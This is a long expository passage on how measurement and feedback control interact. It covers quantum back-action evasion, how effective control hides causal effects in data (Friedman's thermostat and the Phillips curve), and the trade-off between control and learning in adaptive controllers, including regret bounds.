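For a one-femtogram bead measured twice, one microsecond apart, the limit is about 10 picometres, a tenth of the width of an atom. If the first measurement were precise to 1 picometre, the bead's position would be uncertain by about 100 picometres by the time of the second.

Feedback can largely undo this damage, because the light that kicks the bead also carries away a record of where the bead is. What matters is how much of that record reaches the detector. Physicists define the efficiency η as the information gained per unit of disturbance, with 1 as the maximum. In the 2018 bead experiment, the lowest average number of phonons that feedback could reach was

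n = ½(1/√η − 1)

The efficiency there was only 0.0009, which gives about 16 phonons. In the 2021 experiment it was 0.24, which gives about 0.5 phonons, and the bead reached 0.65 phonons. With an efficiency of 1, feedback could in principle remove the last phonon. So back-action alone does not prevent control, but feedback cannot correct disturbances that are not recorded.

### Measuring something else

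Measuring an object's position disturbs its momentum, and the changed momentum later alters the position. In the 1970s, Vladimir Braginsky and others looked for measurements that avoid this second step and called them quantum non-demolition measurements. *Trapping, manipulating and probing ultracold atoms* (2025) explains that such a measurement still creates a disturbance but confines it to quantities that the experimenter doesn't need. *On Realization of Back-Action-Evading Measurements and Quantum Non-Demolition Variables* (2026) states that it must be possible to measure the quantity repeatedly without affecting its future values. The position of a free object does not meet this condition.

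An oscillator offers an escape because its motion repeats. If it starts at position x₀ with momentum p₀ and swings at angular frequency ω, its position at time t is

x(t) = x₀ cos ωt + (p₀/mω) sin ωt

A measurement at the start changes p₀ unpredictably. A quarter of a period later, this disturbance has its full effect on the position. But after half a period the sine term is zero, and the oscillator is at −x₀ however much p₀ changed. Someone who measures only at half-period intervals can therefore track x₀ as precisely as they like.

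In practice, experimenters can get a similar result by making the light brighten and dim in time with the oscillator. *Squeezing and measurement of a mechanical quadrature via PID feedback* (2026) describes this scheme and notes that experimenters have already used back-action evasion to detect weak forces. However, each measurement makes p₀ more uncertain, so the method does not detect a force that changes only p₀.

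Valahu, Stafford and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-Enhanced Multi-Parameter Sensing in a Single Mode*, gave up measurement range instead. They measured small shifts in both the position and the momentum of a trapped ion, but only as remainders after dividing by a fixed step, as a minute hand shows the minutes but not the hour. A shift larger than the step would therefore be ambiguous. The uncertainty principle does not limit how precisely both remainders can be known at once, and the combined variance of the two measurements was less than a third of the standard quantum limit for measuring both quantities.

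Researchers can also let the disturbance happen and then cancel it. *Hybrid quantum network for sensing in the acoustic frequency range* (Novikov, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a cloud of caesium atoms that responds to light as though it had negative mass, so back-action moves it the opposite way from an ordinary object. If one of two entangled beams measures the atoms and the other measures a force sensor, the two disturbances should cancel when the records are added. The team showed that the atoms change the noise as required at frequencies around 10 kilohertz, but they sent the second beam straight to a detector, so the experiment did not test the cancellation on a real force sensor.

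The number of phonons in an undisturbed oscillator stays constant, which makes it another good candidate. In *Quantum jumps of sound*, Makihara, Szakiel and colleagues (2026) measured this number in a sliver of lithium niobate suspended 75 nanometres above a superconducting circuit. Each phonon shifts the circuit's frequency by 328 kilohertz, and a check lasting about 12 microseconds uses this shift to tell whether the number of phonons is odd or even. Since the resonator almost never held more than one phonon, the check effectively distinguished one from none. A single check was right only 68% of the time, but after six consecutive checks indicated a phonon, the probability that there was exactly one reached 85%. In runs of 294 further checks, the team could see the phonon disappear in a sudden jump, whereas a position measurement would have shown only a smooth decay.

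Even this measurement had a 1.3% chance of destroying the phonon with each check, so Makihara and colleagues call it about 99% non-demolition. But around 170 checks fit into a phonon's normal lifetime of 2.1 milliseconds, and continuous monitoring cut that lifetime to 0.65 milliseconds. They expect that better engineering could reduce the loss. No engineering can recover the timing of the vibration, however, because knowing the number of phonons exactly leaves it completely uncertain where the resonator is in its swing. This matters little if the goal is to keep the vibration weak, since the number of phonons is then the controlled variable, but the measurement would not help someone hold the resonator at a particular position.

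## How successful control hides its effect in the data

When a controller works well, its actions and their results look unrelated in the data, so an observer may wrongly conclude that the actions do nothing. This can happen even if the sensor is perfect and measuring disturbs nothing.

### A regression that finds nothing

Let y be the controlled variable, u the controller's action and d the disturbance, with

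y = u + d

The outcome y is the sum of the controller's action u and a disturbance with two independent parts, s and e. The controller can measure s, which has a variance of 9, but not e, which has a variance of 1. If the target is zero, the controller does best by setting u = −s, which leaves y = e.

This cuts the variance of y from 10 to 1. But an observer who uses regression to fit a straight line to the records of u and y will find a slope of 0. Only the part of the disturbance that the controller couldn't detect remains in y, and the controller's actions can't correlate with that part. They correlate with the whole disturbance at about −0.95, although they don't affect it.

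Seeing s as well doesn't help the observer. If the observer fits y = bu + cs, the true values of b and c are both 1. But u always equals −s, so bu + cs reduces to (c − b)s, and the data show only that b and c are equal. Values of 0 and 0 fit exactly as well as 1 and 1. Statisticians call this perfect multicollinearity, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

Suppose now that the controller responds with the wrong strength, setting u = −hs. The slope of y on u is then 1 − 1/h:

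| Strength of response, h | Variance of y | Slope of y on u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 21.25 | 0.6 |

The true effect is 1 in every row. A controller that responds at half the ideal strength still removes about two-thirds of the variance, yet the slope makes its actions look harmful. A controller that overreacts enough to double the variance gets a slope closer to 1.

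### Friedman's thermostat

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to judge whether governments were steadying their economies. In the 1960s, A. R. Prest tried to infer the effectiveness of policy from the correlation between public spending and the use of industrial capacity, and G. D. N. Worswick replied that little or nothing could be inferred from it. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, sided with Worswick. Peston notes that Kareken and Solow had already argued against Milton Friedman in 1963 that changes in money would have no correlation with the level of economic activity if monetary policy were perfectly successful.

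Peston's model adds a delay: the government sets spending after seeing this period's output, and that spending affects output in the next period. Under the best possible rule, spending is perfectly correlated with output in the same period, because the government sets it in response to that output, but uncorrelated with the next period's output, which it affects.

Peston concluded that the sign of the correlation does not help in judging a policy. This is slightly too strong, because Peston's formula omits the sign of the policy response. With that sign included, and if spending is known to raise output, a negative correlation arises only when policy is helping but responding too weakly, as in the second row of the table, though a positive correlation can still mean almost anything.

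Also in 1972, A. W. H. Phillips wrote that observations from a period of control "cannot be used to obtain improved estimates of the parameters", the numbers that describe how strongly each variable affects the outcome. *How to Improve Inflation Targeting at the Bank of Canada* (2002), by the Canadian economist Nick Rowe, opens with this remark and explains it by multicollinearity.

Rowe later popularized the idea as "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In his example, a house has an oil furnace and a very good thermostat. The furnace burns more oil on cold days and less on warm ones, and the indoor temperature never changes. Someone who knew nothing about furnaces might conclude from the records that neither oil nor the weather affects the indoor temperature, and switch off the furnace to save money. The American Prospect quotes another of Rowe's versions, in which a passenger watches a driver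 keep a steady speed on a hilly road. The name comes from Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), which credits the US Federal Reserve with keeping prices much steadier since the 1980s than in its first seven decades.

The thermostat argument is easy to abuse. It explains why an effective policy instrument may show no correlation with its target, but a useless instrument would show none either, so the missing correlation is not evidence that the policy works. Beckworth (2017), in *Monetary Policy Analysis is Hard*, applies the argument to the Great Moderation, the period of steadier growth that began in the 1980s. During those years, US money growth had almost no relationship with the growth of nominal GDP (total spending, not adjusted for inflation), but it had a strong negative relationship with the growth of velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. Beckworth takes this as a sign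 that the Federal Reserve was offsetting changes in velocity.

But economists calculate velocity by dividing nominal GDP by the quantity of money. If nominal GDP grows steadily for any reason, faster money growth must show up as slower growth in velocity, so the graphs would look the same even if money had no effect. Beckworth's comparison with earlier decades is better evidence, because money and nominal GDP moved together to some extent before the Federal Reserve began to stabilise spending. However, that correlation doesn't establish which caused the other.

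### Inferring the target from the misses

If good control leaves only unpredictable errors, an outsider can use the errors to work out what the controller was aiming at. *Identifying A Policymaker's Target* (Rowe and Yetman, 2001) did this for the Bank of Canada, assuming that its interest rate takes six to eight quarters to affect inflation. If the Bank was aiming at 2 per cent, nothing it knew eight quarters earlier should predict how far inflation was from 2 per cent. If something does predict the misses, either the Bank had a different target or it made poor use of its information.

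Rowe and Yetman found breaks at the end of 1982 and in early 1991 in data from 1971 to 2001. The best-fitting inflation targets for the three periods were 8.12, 4.11 and 1.61 per cent. Within each period, past inflation, output growth, money growth and interest rates did not predict inflation's deviations from the estimated target well enough to reject that target. The second break is close to February 1991, when the Bank and the government announced their first inflation targets.

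The dates are more convincing than the targets, because uncontrolled inflation that varied unpredictably around 8 per cent in the 1970s would have passed the same test. Rowe and Yetman also acknowledge that the test assumes a single goal, a correct guess about the time lag and a bank that understands the economy.

In the 2002 paper, Rowe used the same idea to find mistakes in a policy by deliberately leaving the instrument out of the regression. In the example above, y = (1 − h)s + e, so a regression of y on s alone has a slope of 1 − h. A slope of zero means the controller responds to s correctly, a positive slope that it responds too weakly, and a negative slope that it responds too strongly. If the instrument's power is unknown, the slope gives the direction of the mistake but not the size of the correction.

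Between late 1992 and 2001, the Bank's overnight interest rate had a correlation of only −0.03 with the misses in core inflation (which excludes food, energy and the effect of indirect taxes) eight quarters later. Rowe infers that the Bank responded about correctly on average. But some individual indicators did predict the misses. Growth in currency in circulation, which Rowe admits to having included "only by sheer accident", had a correlation of 0.35 with later misses in core inflation, which suggests that the Bank paid it too little attention. US inflation had a correlation of −0.50 with later misses in total inflation, which suggests that the Bank overreacted to it. These two results are shaky, because Rowe tried a dozen indicators at seven time lags on only 36 quarters of data, and some would have looked important by chance.

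Rowe also offers a different reading of Goodhart's law, prompted by the economist John Chant. When a central bank starts to use a statistical relationship, the relationship may seem to collapse because the bank is now cancelling its effects, even though nobody else has changed their behaviour. In that case, the relationship should reappear if the bank stops, whereas one that broke because people adapted may not.

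### Causes without correlations

Control also undermines a general method for finding causes. Researchers who can't run experiments often draw diagrams with an arrow for each direct cause, then use the correlations in their data to rule some diagrams out. To do so, they usually assume faithfulness, roughly the principle that causes show up as correlations. Two effects could cancel exactly and leave no correlation, but this would be such a coincidence that researchers feel safe ignoring it.

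Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that control systems cancel effects by design. Kennaway simulated an integral controller, which acts on a running total of past errors, under a smooth random disturbance. The correlation between the controller's action and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the controller only through the controlled variable. The controlled variable's correlations with the action and the disturbance were 0.002 and 0.043, neither distinguishable from zero. Someone who relied on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out, would therefore infer a direct causal link between the disturbance and the action and miss the links that both have with the controlled variable.

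In the worked example, the slope is zero only if h is exactly 1, but Kennaway's result doesn't depend on such an exact value. An integral controller changes its action at a rate proportional to the error. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, so an action that stays within bounds has no correlation with the error. This remains true when the controller's settings change, which is why Kennaway calls the violation of faithfulness robust.

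Control leaves more evidence of its effect when it is careless. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, Shalizi (2021) imagines setting the heating each morning according to the outdoor temperature, but a little sloppily. A regression of the indoor temperature on both the heating and the outdoor temperature then recovers both effects correctly. In the worked example, this means setting u = −s + v, where v is an independent random slip with variance q. Because u is no longer an exact copy of s, the observer can separate their effects.

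The slips make control worse, raising the variance of y to 1 + q. With n observations, the typical error in the estimated effect is about 1/√(nq). If the true effect is 1 and there are 100 observations, slips with a variance of 1 reduce the typical error to about 0.1 but double the variance of y. Slips with a variance of 0.01 barely affect y, but the typical error is then about 1, as large as the effect.

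Rowe has a good objection to relying on such slips in practice: an apparent slip may be a response to something the observer can't see. Suppose s is the sum of s₁ and s₂, and the controller sees both but the observer sees only s₁. The action no longer looks like an exact copy of anything, so the regression runs without trouble. But the apparent slips cancel s₂, so the estimated effect is again zero. More data would only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

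### Inflation targeting and its signal

An inflation-targeting central bank adjusts a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near an announced figure, usually 2 per cent. Higher rates discourage spending, and weaker demand slows the rise in prices. That last step relies on the Phillips curve, a relationship named after A. W. H. Phillips in which inflation rises when unemployment is low or output is above the level the economy can sustain.

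By the 2010s, the Phillips curve had become hard to find in the data. Beckworth describes a 2017 report by Cecchetti and colleagues that found no relationship between US inflation and spare capacity, expected inflation or money growth. They thought expectations had probably stopped predicting inflation because the Federal Reserve had stabilised them, rather than because expectations are unimportant.

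Rowe made a stronger claim, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Nick Rowe* (2015), that inflation targeting may have damaged the signal it relies on. In the standard Calvo model of pricing, the firms that change their prices in any period are a representative sample of all firms, so inflation is a perfect indicator of whether monetary policy is too loose or too tight. In reality, some prices change much more often than others, so inflation is a noisy indicator. Rowe argues that targeting inflation also makes it stickier (slower to respond to demand), while the noise remains.

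Suppose changes in demand contribute a variance of 4 to inflation and noise contributes 1. If prices start to respond half as strongly to demand, its contribution falls to 1 and its share of the variance drops from 80 to 50 per cent. When control shrinks the error in a loop with an exact sensor, an observer could still recover the disturbance by multiplying the reading. The problem is worse here because multiplying the reading would magnify the noise as well.

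Rowe cites the recession that began in late 2007, when inflation gave little warning of how far demand was falling. The Mercatus Center recounts that the Federal Reserve voted on 16 September 2008 to leave its interest rate at 2 per cent, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Rowe argues that nominal GDP gave a clear and correct signal, so central banks might do better to target it instead of inflation.

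The economist Stephen Gordon gives the example of a target path for Canadian nominal GDP that rises 5 per cent a year, from 2 per cent inflation and 3 per cent real growth. If nominal GDP grew only 3 per cent one year, the central bank would aim for about 7 per cent the next to get back to the path. Romer (2018) calls such a path self-correcting and warns that the price level can be a poor guide to policy.

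Nominal GDP has an advantage over inflation as a target if prices have become sticky. A 5 per cent fall in demand lowers nominal GDP by about 5 per cent whether prices or output drop, but inflation reflects the fall only if prices drop. But changing the target would not make the effects of policy easier to estimate. If a central bank kept nominal GDP on its path, nominal GDP would stop correlating with the bank's instrument, just as inflation does now.

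The economist Christopher Ragan also raised practical objections in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He argued that an ageing population will slow Canada's real growth for decades, so a fixed path for nominal GDP would mean steadily rising inflation. Repeatedly revising the path, he said, would be very hard to explain to the public. Rowe claims only that nominal GDP may be a better target than a single noisy signal, not that it is ideal.

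### The vanishing Phillips curve

According to McGill University, Rowe has also suggested that the flattening of the Phillips curve may be an artefact of inflation targeting. *Optimal inflation and the identification of the Phillips curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2020) developed this explanation in a model where the curve always holds but is hidden in the data.

A simplified version shows how. Let π be the gap between inflation and its target, and x the gap between output and its sustainable level. Hold expectations fixed, and let the true curve be

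π = 0.5x + z

where z is a cost shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The central bank dislikes both gaps and chooses x to minimise π² + 0.25x². The best choice always satisfies

π = −0.5x

If costs push inflation up by 1, the bank lets output fall by 1, and inflation ends up 0.5 above target. If costs push inflation down by 1, both gaps have the opposite sign. Every point in the data therefore lies on a line with a slope of −0.5, although the true curve has a slope of +0.5. Changes in demand would trace out the true curve, but the bank offsets them before they affect inflation or output.

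To get around this, McLeay and Tenreyro used data from US metropolitan areas. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset both a slump in one city and a boom in another. Comparing cities within the same period also removes the effects of shocks and changes in expectations that affect the whole country equally. The relationship between unemployment and inflation was steeper in these comparisons than in national data, as expected if national policy had been hiding it.

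The curve may instead have flattened, perhaps because firms adjust prices less often when inflation is low. Or it may never have been steep, and inflation may have fallen in the 1980s mainly because people came to expect less of it. Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and Steinsson favoured the second explanation in a 2022 study of US states, finding a gentle slope even in the early 1980s and only modest flattening since. Both regional studies are evidence against the idea that the curve disappeared, but its steepness remains in dispute. A local slope can also differ from the national one, because many goods cost much the same everywhere and workers can move.

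Inflation stopped being stable during the pandemic. It rose well above 2 per cent in almost all advanced economies and later fell sharply, as White (2026) notes in *Rethinking Inflation Targeting*, which calls for a fundamental review of the framework. In the United States, inflation peaked at about 9 per cent in mid-2022 and fell to about 3 per cent a year later, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent.

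The surge showed that inflation could move far from its target, but it did not establish how steep the Phillips curve is. The rise in inflation is consistent with a curve that becomes steep when workers are scarce, and also with a gentle curve that energy prices and broken supply chains pushed upwards. Inflation then fell without a rise in unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with a simple, steep curve, although recovering supply or employers cutting vacancies before jobs could explain it. Poor control made inflation vary again, but demand, supply and policy were all changing at once, so the data still could not separate their effects.

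### Finding variation that control has not removed

To measure what an action does, an observer needs the action to vary for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. The most direct way to arrange this is for the controller to add random changes to its action and announce or record them. In the worked example, someone who knows each v can regress y on v alone and find the true slope of 1 without seeing s. This also answers Rowe's objection about hidden information, because the observer knows which changes were random. For a central bank, though, an announcement can change what people expect, so a declared experiment may not have the same effect as an ordinary change in interest rates. Random changes also make the controller perform worse, and how much performance it should give up to learn is a separate problem.

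Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* quotes Rowe's comparison with someone who doesn't know which way to turn a steering wheel and finds out by turning it at random in an open field. Rowe treats Sweden as an accidental experiment of this kind. Its central bank raised interest rates because it feared financial instability, inflation fell, and the bank then had to cut rates to below where they had started. Because the bank did not raise rates to control inflation, this is better evidence of how rates affect inflation than an ordinary rate rise, but it is a single case, and other influences on inflation may also have changed.

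Rowe shows that an observer can also generally estimate the effects of both the instrument and the indicators if the target varies independently of the indicators. If the controller raises its target by one unit and y rises by only half a unit on average, its instrument is half as powerful as it believes. Canada's target varied little, falling from 3 to 2 per cent between 1992 and 1995 and then staying there.

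An experimenter also has to choose the right thing to vary. Kennaway notes that in some control systems, the lack of a response to an experiment is a sign of a causal connection. If someone opens a window and the thermostat keeps the room warm, the furnace burns more oil, so the window's effect shows up on the oil gauge instead of in the room's temperature. To find out how much the oil heats the room, the experimenter has to take the furnace off its thermostat and set it by hand.

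## Learning about a system while controlling it

Engineers can choose a controller's settings in advance if they know how the system will respond, but designers of aircraft autopilots in the 1950s often didn't know this. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that high-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that no fixed settings suited them all, so designers wanted autopilots that would adjust their own settings in flight. Such an autopilot has to learn from data that its own actions have shaped. An outside observer who runs regressions on a well-controlled system has the same problem, but only the autopilot can change those actions.

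Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that when a controller has to learn about a system while controlling it, each action both steers the system and produces data about how the system responds. Feldbaum called this dual control and argued that dual control needs both caution, because the controller's estimates may be wrong, and probing, because some actions produce better data than others.

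Caution conflicts with probing because smaller actions reveal less about the system. Suppose the next state will be x + bu plus noise, where u is the action, and the aim is to bring the state to zero. The controller's estimate of b is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate were certain, the best action would be −x. The action that minimises the expected square of the next state is only half as large, because a large action could leave the state far from zero if b is far from 1. But the information gained about b grows with the square of the action, so halving the action yields a quarter of the information. Initial uncertainty can therefore make a controller act cautiously and so stay uncertain for a long time.

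An ideal dual controller would account for how each action affects all its later estimates, but for most systems nobody can carry out that calculation. Designers usually rely instead on certainty equivalence, in which the controller estimates the system from its data and then acts as if the estimate were true. Such a controller uses neither caution nor probing, so it learns only what its actions happen to reveal. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) traces certainty equivalence to Herbert Simon in 1956.

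### Different systems that look the same

A system with one state and one action is enough to show how little that can be. Let

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1)

where w is random noise with a variance of 1. Each step costs x² + u², so deviations and actions are equally expensive. If a and b are known, the best rule is u = −kx, where

k = abp/(1 + b²p)

and p is the positive solution of p = 1 + a²p/(1 + b²p). This p is also the average cost per step under the best rule.

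For a = b = 1, the equation reduces to p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618 and the best gain k is about 0.618. Under this rule, the next state is (a − bk)x plus noise. The factor a − bk, which engineers call the closed loop, is 0.382 here, so a deviation shrinks to about 38% of its size in one step.

Now take a second system with a = 1.309 and b = 1.5. It responds more strongly to actions, but its deviations also grow when nothing opposes them. With a gain of 0.618, its closed loop is 1.309 − 1.5 × 0.618, which is again 0.382. The two systems then produce data with exactly the same statistics, as does any other system for which a = 0.382 + 0.618b:

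| b | a | Best gain | Closed loop at best gain | Cost per step at best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 1.528 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| 1.5 | 1.309 | 0.683 | 0.285 | 1.596 |
| 2 | 1.618 | 0.698 | 0.223 | 1.564 |

At a gain of 0.618, every system in the table has a cost of 1.618 per step. Suppose the true system is the third one, but a certainty-equivalent controller has settled on the estimate a = b = 1. The estimate predicts a closed loop of 0.382 and a cost of 1.618, and both predictions are correct. Data collected at this gain, however much there is, can't show that a gain of 0.683 would be better. The mistake raises the cost by about 0.022 per step, or 1.4%, which is about 224 over 10,000 steps.

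Ziemann and Sandberg credit Lin and colleagues in 1985 and Polderman in 1986 with noticing that the best feedback rule is typically a poor experiment for learning about the system. Under such a rule, the action is always the same multiple of the state, so their effects can't be separated. An outside observer's regressions have the same problem, perfect multicollinearity.

### Persistent excitation

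An adaptive controller can learn every parameter only if its signals vary enough. Suppose an output equals θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂, where the signals φ₁ and φ₂ are measurable and the true parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are 2 and 1. If both signals stay at 1, the output is always 3, and estimates of 3 and 0 fit as well as the true values. If φ₁ stays at 1 while φ₂ alternates between 1 and −1, the output alternates between 3 and 1, and only the true values fit.

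Engineers call signals like the second pair persistently exciting. The formal condition is that there must be some window length and some α > 0 such that, over every window of that length,

Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI

where φ is the vector of signals and I is the identity matrix. In other words, whichever combination of parameters one picks, each window contains at least a fixed amount of evidence about it. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, shows that if the measurement noise is Gaussian, the sum on the left is the Fisher information multiplied by the noise variance. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown parameter. With both signals stuck at 1, the information about the sum of the two parameters keeps growing, but the information about their difference is zero.

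Designers sometimes keep estimates from wandering by adding a penalty for large values. Patil points out that this makes the estimate unique without making the data more informative. The penalty selects one of the candidates that fit the data equally well. Storing old data is more useful because the controller can keep the information from an earlier, varied period, but this helps only while the system stays the same.

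### Control without identification

An adaptive controller can track its target even without persistent excitation. In the example above, estimates of 3 and 0 predict the output perfectly as long as both signals stay at 1. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the usual proof that adaptive controllers are stable, which defines a quantity V as the squared tracking error (the gap between the output and its target) plus the squared errors in the parameter estimates. The rule for updating the estimates makes V fall whenever the tracking error is not zero. Without disturbances, the tracking error therefore shrinks to zero and the updates stop with it, whether or not the estimates have reached the true values.

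Annaswamy and Fradkov regard this as an advantage. For an aircraft it clearly is, because the autopilot has to keep the plane in the air before it has learned the plane's parameters. But the guarantee only covers tracking, and a controller can track its target without minimising its cost function.

Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues make the difference precise for noise-free data in *Data informativity* (2019). They ask when data are good enough to design a controller that works for every system consistent with the data. Data that are too poor to identify the system can still be good enough to stabilise it. Minimising a quadratic cost like the one above essentially requires data good enough to identify the system. The table illustrates both results. A gain of 0.618 stabilises every system with a = 0.382 + 0.618b, but it is the best gain for only one of them.

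### Bursting

Real systems have disturbances and imperfect sensors, so the tracking error never quite disappears and the estimates keep moving. The estimates can drift if the signals vary too little to constrain them. Many algorithms also gradually discard old data to follow changes in the system. During a long period when the signals vary little, such an algorithm may discard the only data that identified the system.

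Anderson showed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) that several widely known algorithms can produce bursting, in which long periods of good control alternate with short outbreaks of bad control. Suppose the true system has a = b = 1 and the controller only wants to bring the state to zero, so it sets its gain to its estimate of a divided by its estimate of b. While the state and the actions are close to zero, the records contain little except noise, and the estimates drift, say to 1.2 and 0.5. The gain is then 2.4, so each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and a deviation of 0.01 grows beyond 1 in 14 steps. These large swings provide enough information to bring both estimates back to about 1. The system then settles, and the drift can begin again.

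Anderson's remedy was to add input signals containing many frequencies, so that the data would stay informative. A reviewer remarked that bursting does not occur with certain algorithms that Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich published in 1981. The problem still extends beyond a few bad designs, because *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) constructs a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods and derives a limit on their worst-case performance when excitation is too weak.

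One way to suppress bursts is to use a dead zone, where the controller stops updating its estimates while the error is small enough to be noise. This prevents drift during calm periods but adds no information. If the system changes during such a period, the controller will not detect the change until the error grows.

### Why information costs regret

A controller's regret is the extra cost it pays compared with one that had the correct model from the start. Ziemann and Sandberg relate regret to information. Informally, for any policy (a rule for choosing actions),

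Fisher information of the policy = Fisher information of the optimal policy + a term of the order of its regret

A policy must therefore perform noticeably worse than the optimal policy to produce much better data. This matters most if the optimal policy is uninformative, meaning that some change in the parameters would alter the best controller but leave the data produced under the optimal policy unchanged.

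For the system with a = b = 1, let d = u + 0.618x be the difference between the controller's action and the best action. Over a long run, the regret is 2.618 times the sum of d². The change that cannot be detected under the optimal policy raises b by a small amount δ and a by 0.618δ. It shifts the next state by δ(0.618x + u), which equals δd, so it has no effect on the data if the controller always takes the best action. The Fisher information about δ is the sum of d², which is the regret divided by 2.618.

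This leads to a lower limit on the regret, because errors in δ are costly too. With information J, the squared error in an estimate of δ is typically at least about 1/J. Near b = 1, the best gain changes by 0.236 for each unit of δ, and using a slightly wrong gain then costs about 0.171/J per step. Over T steps, the regret R must be at least about 0.171T/J. Substituting J = R/2.618 gives

R ≥ 0.447T/R

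and hence R ≥ 0.67√T. At T = 10,000, that is about 67.

This calculation is rough, but Ziemann and Sandberg prove rigorous lower limits of the same order for a large class of systems. Their limits apply to the worst case among the systems near a given one. No such limit can hold for a single system, because a controller that happened to start with the correct estimate would have no regret. Researchers had known lower limits of order log T for decades, but the first of order √T date from around 2020. Algorithms that achieve regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, have existed since 2011.

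### The price of probing

The recorded random changes that would help an outside observer also let a controller escape from an uninformative policy. In the example, a random change, or probe, with variance q costs 2.618q. If J is the sum of the variances of all the probes, the total price of learning about δ is roughly

2.618J + 0.171T/J

The first term is the loss from probing and the second is the loss from the errors that remain. Over 10,000 steps, the total is smallest at J ≈ 26, which the controller could reach with 26 early probes of variance 1. Each term is then about 67, for a total of about 134. With J = 5 the total rises to about 355 because the estimate stays poor, and with J = 100 it is about 279 because most of the probing is unnecessary. The smallest total grows as 1.34√T, the same rate as the lower limit.

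Probing adds little to the total loss from running the system, which is about 16,180 over the same period, but it can still add more than it saves. For the earlier controller, which assumes a = b = 1 when the truth is a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, never learning adds about 224 to the loss over 10,000 steps. Learning by probing would add about 95, using the constants for the true system. Over 1,000 steps, never learning adds 22 and probing adds about 30. The two are equal at about 1,800 steps, so a controller that will run for less time than that does better not to probe.

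### When ignorance is harmless

An optimal policy can hide a change in the system that would not affect the best controller, so regret need not always grow as √T. Ziemann and Sandberg left open whether faster learning is always possible when the optimal policy hides no change that would affect the best controller. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, September 2026) proves that it is, for a class of linear systems.

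Liu considers the small changes in a system's parameters that would not affect its behaviour under its optimal feedback, and calls them invisible. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible change alters the best gain, at least to first order. Formally, write Z(v) for the effect that a parameter change v has on the closed loop while the gain stays fixed, and DK(v) for the rate at which the best gain changes in the direction v. The condition is

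Z(v) = 0 implies DK(v) = 0

The worst-case regret then depends on which of three situations applies:

| Situation | Growth of regret | Size at T = 10,000, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| The best gain does not change to first order in any direction | Bounded | Constant |
| The best gain changes, but only in visible directions | log T | 9 |
| The best gain changes in some invisible direction | √T | 100 |

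At a million steps, the last two figures are 14 and 1,000. The logarithm arises because a nearly optimal controller gets information about visible changes without extra regret. After t steps, the squared error of its estimates is proportional to 1/t, and so is the regret this error adds at that step. Total regret is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T.

These rates apply to systems whose distance from a known model is at most a constant times T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 times that constant at T = 10,000. At this distance, a controller that never updates the known model has a gain error of order T^(−1/4). Its regret is of order T times the squared error, which is √T. Learning reduces this rate to log T if controller identifiability holds, but if identifiability fails, no learning method improves on the √T rate of never updating the model.

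Liu compares a harmless invisible change with a harmful one. In both cases the state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and the best rule for the known model is u = −0.3x₁. In the harmless case, an unknown parameter s adds s(u + 0.3x₁) to x₂ at each step. This term is always zero under the best rule, so the data contain no information about s. The rule remains the best one whatever s is, because any other action would needlessly disturb x₂. In the harmful case, s makes x₁ more persistent and strengthens the action's effect on it. These changes cancel under the same rule, but the best gain rises by about 0.15 per unit of s.

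Liu also constructs a controller that estimates only the visible part of the system. In simulations of 16,384 steps, its control improved as the error in its gain kept falling, even though its overall parameter error approached the size of the invisible part.

Such harmless ignorance is unusual, however. Liu proves that if the objective penalizes actions and the matrix that maps each state to the next is invertible, controller identifiability holds only if the optimal policy reveals every parameter. In the one-state example, this applies whenever a ≠ 0. If both a and b are unknown, the controller cannot avoid regret of order √T. If an engineer already knows one of them, the closed loop reveals the other, and regret of order log T is possible near the known model.

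Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, had already found a similar division for nonlinear systems controlled over repeated episodes. If the optimal policy is persistently exciting, their algorithm explores for a while, then relies on certainty equivalence, and its regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Otherwise, they guarantee only a square-root rate. Their condition is stricter than Liu's because it requires the data to identify every parameter, including any that do not affect the optimal policy.

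### Minimum-variance control

The conflict between control and learning can disappear when actions carry no penalty. The only goal in minimum-variance control is to keep the output as steady as possible. According to Ziemann and Sandberg, Gevers and Ljung found in 1986 that the best experiment for designing a minimum-variance controller is to run that controller.

In the one-state example, the best gain is then a/b, which makes the closed loop zero whatever a and b are. A controller can therefore use Rowe's test for policy mistakes: its gain is right only if the present state does not help to predict the next one. But when the objective penalizes actions, the best closed loop depends on the system, as the table of four systems shows. A measured closed loop of 0.382 is ideal for one system and too high for another, and the controller has not identified which of them it is controlling.

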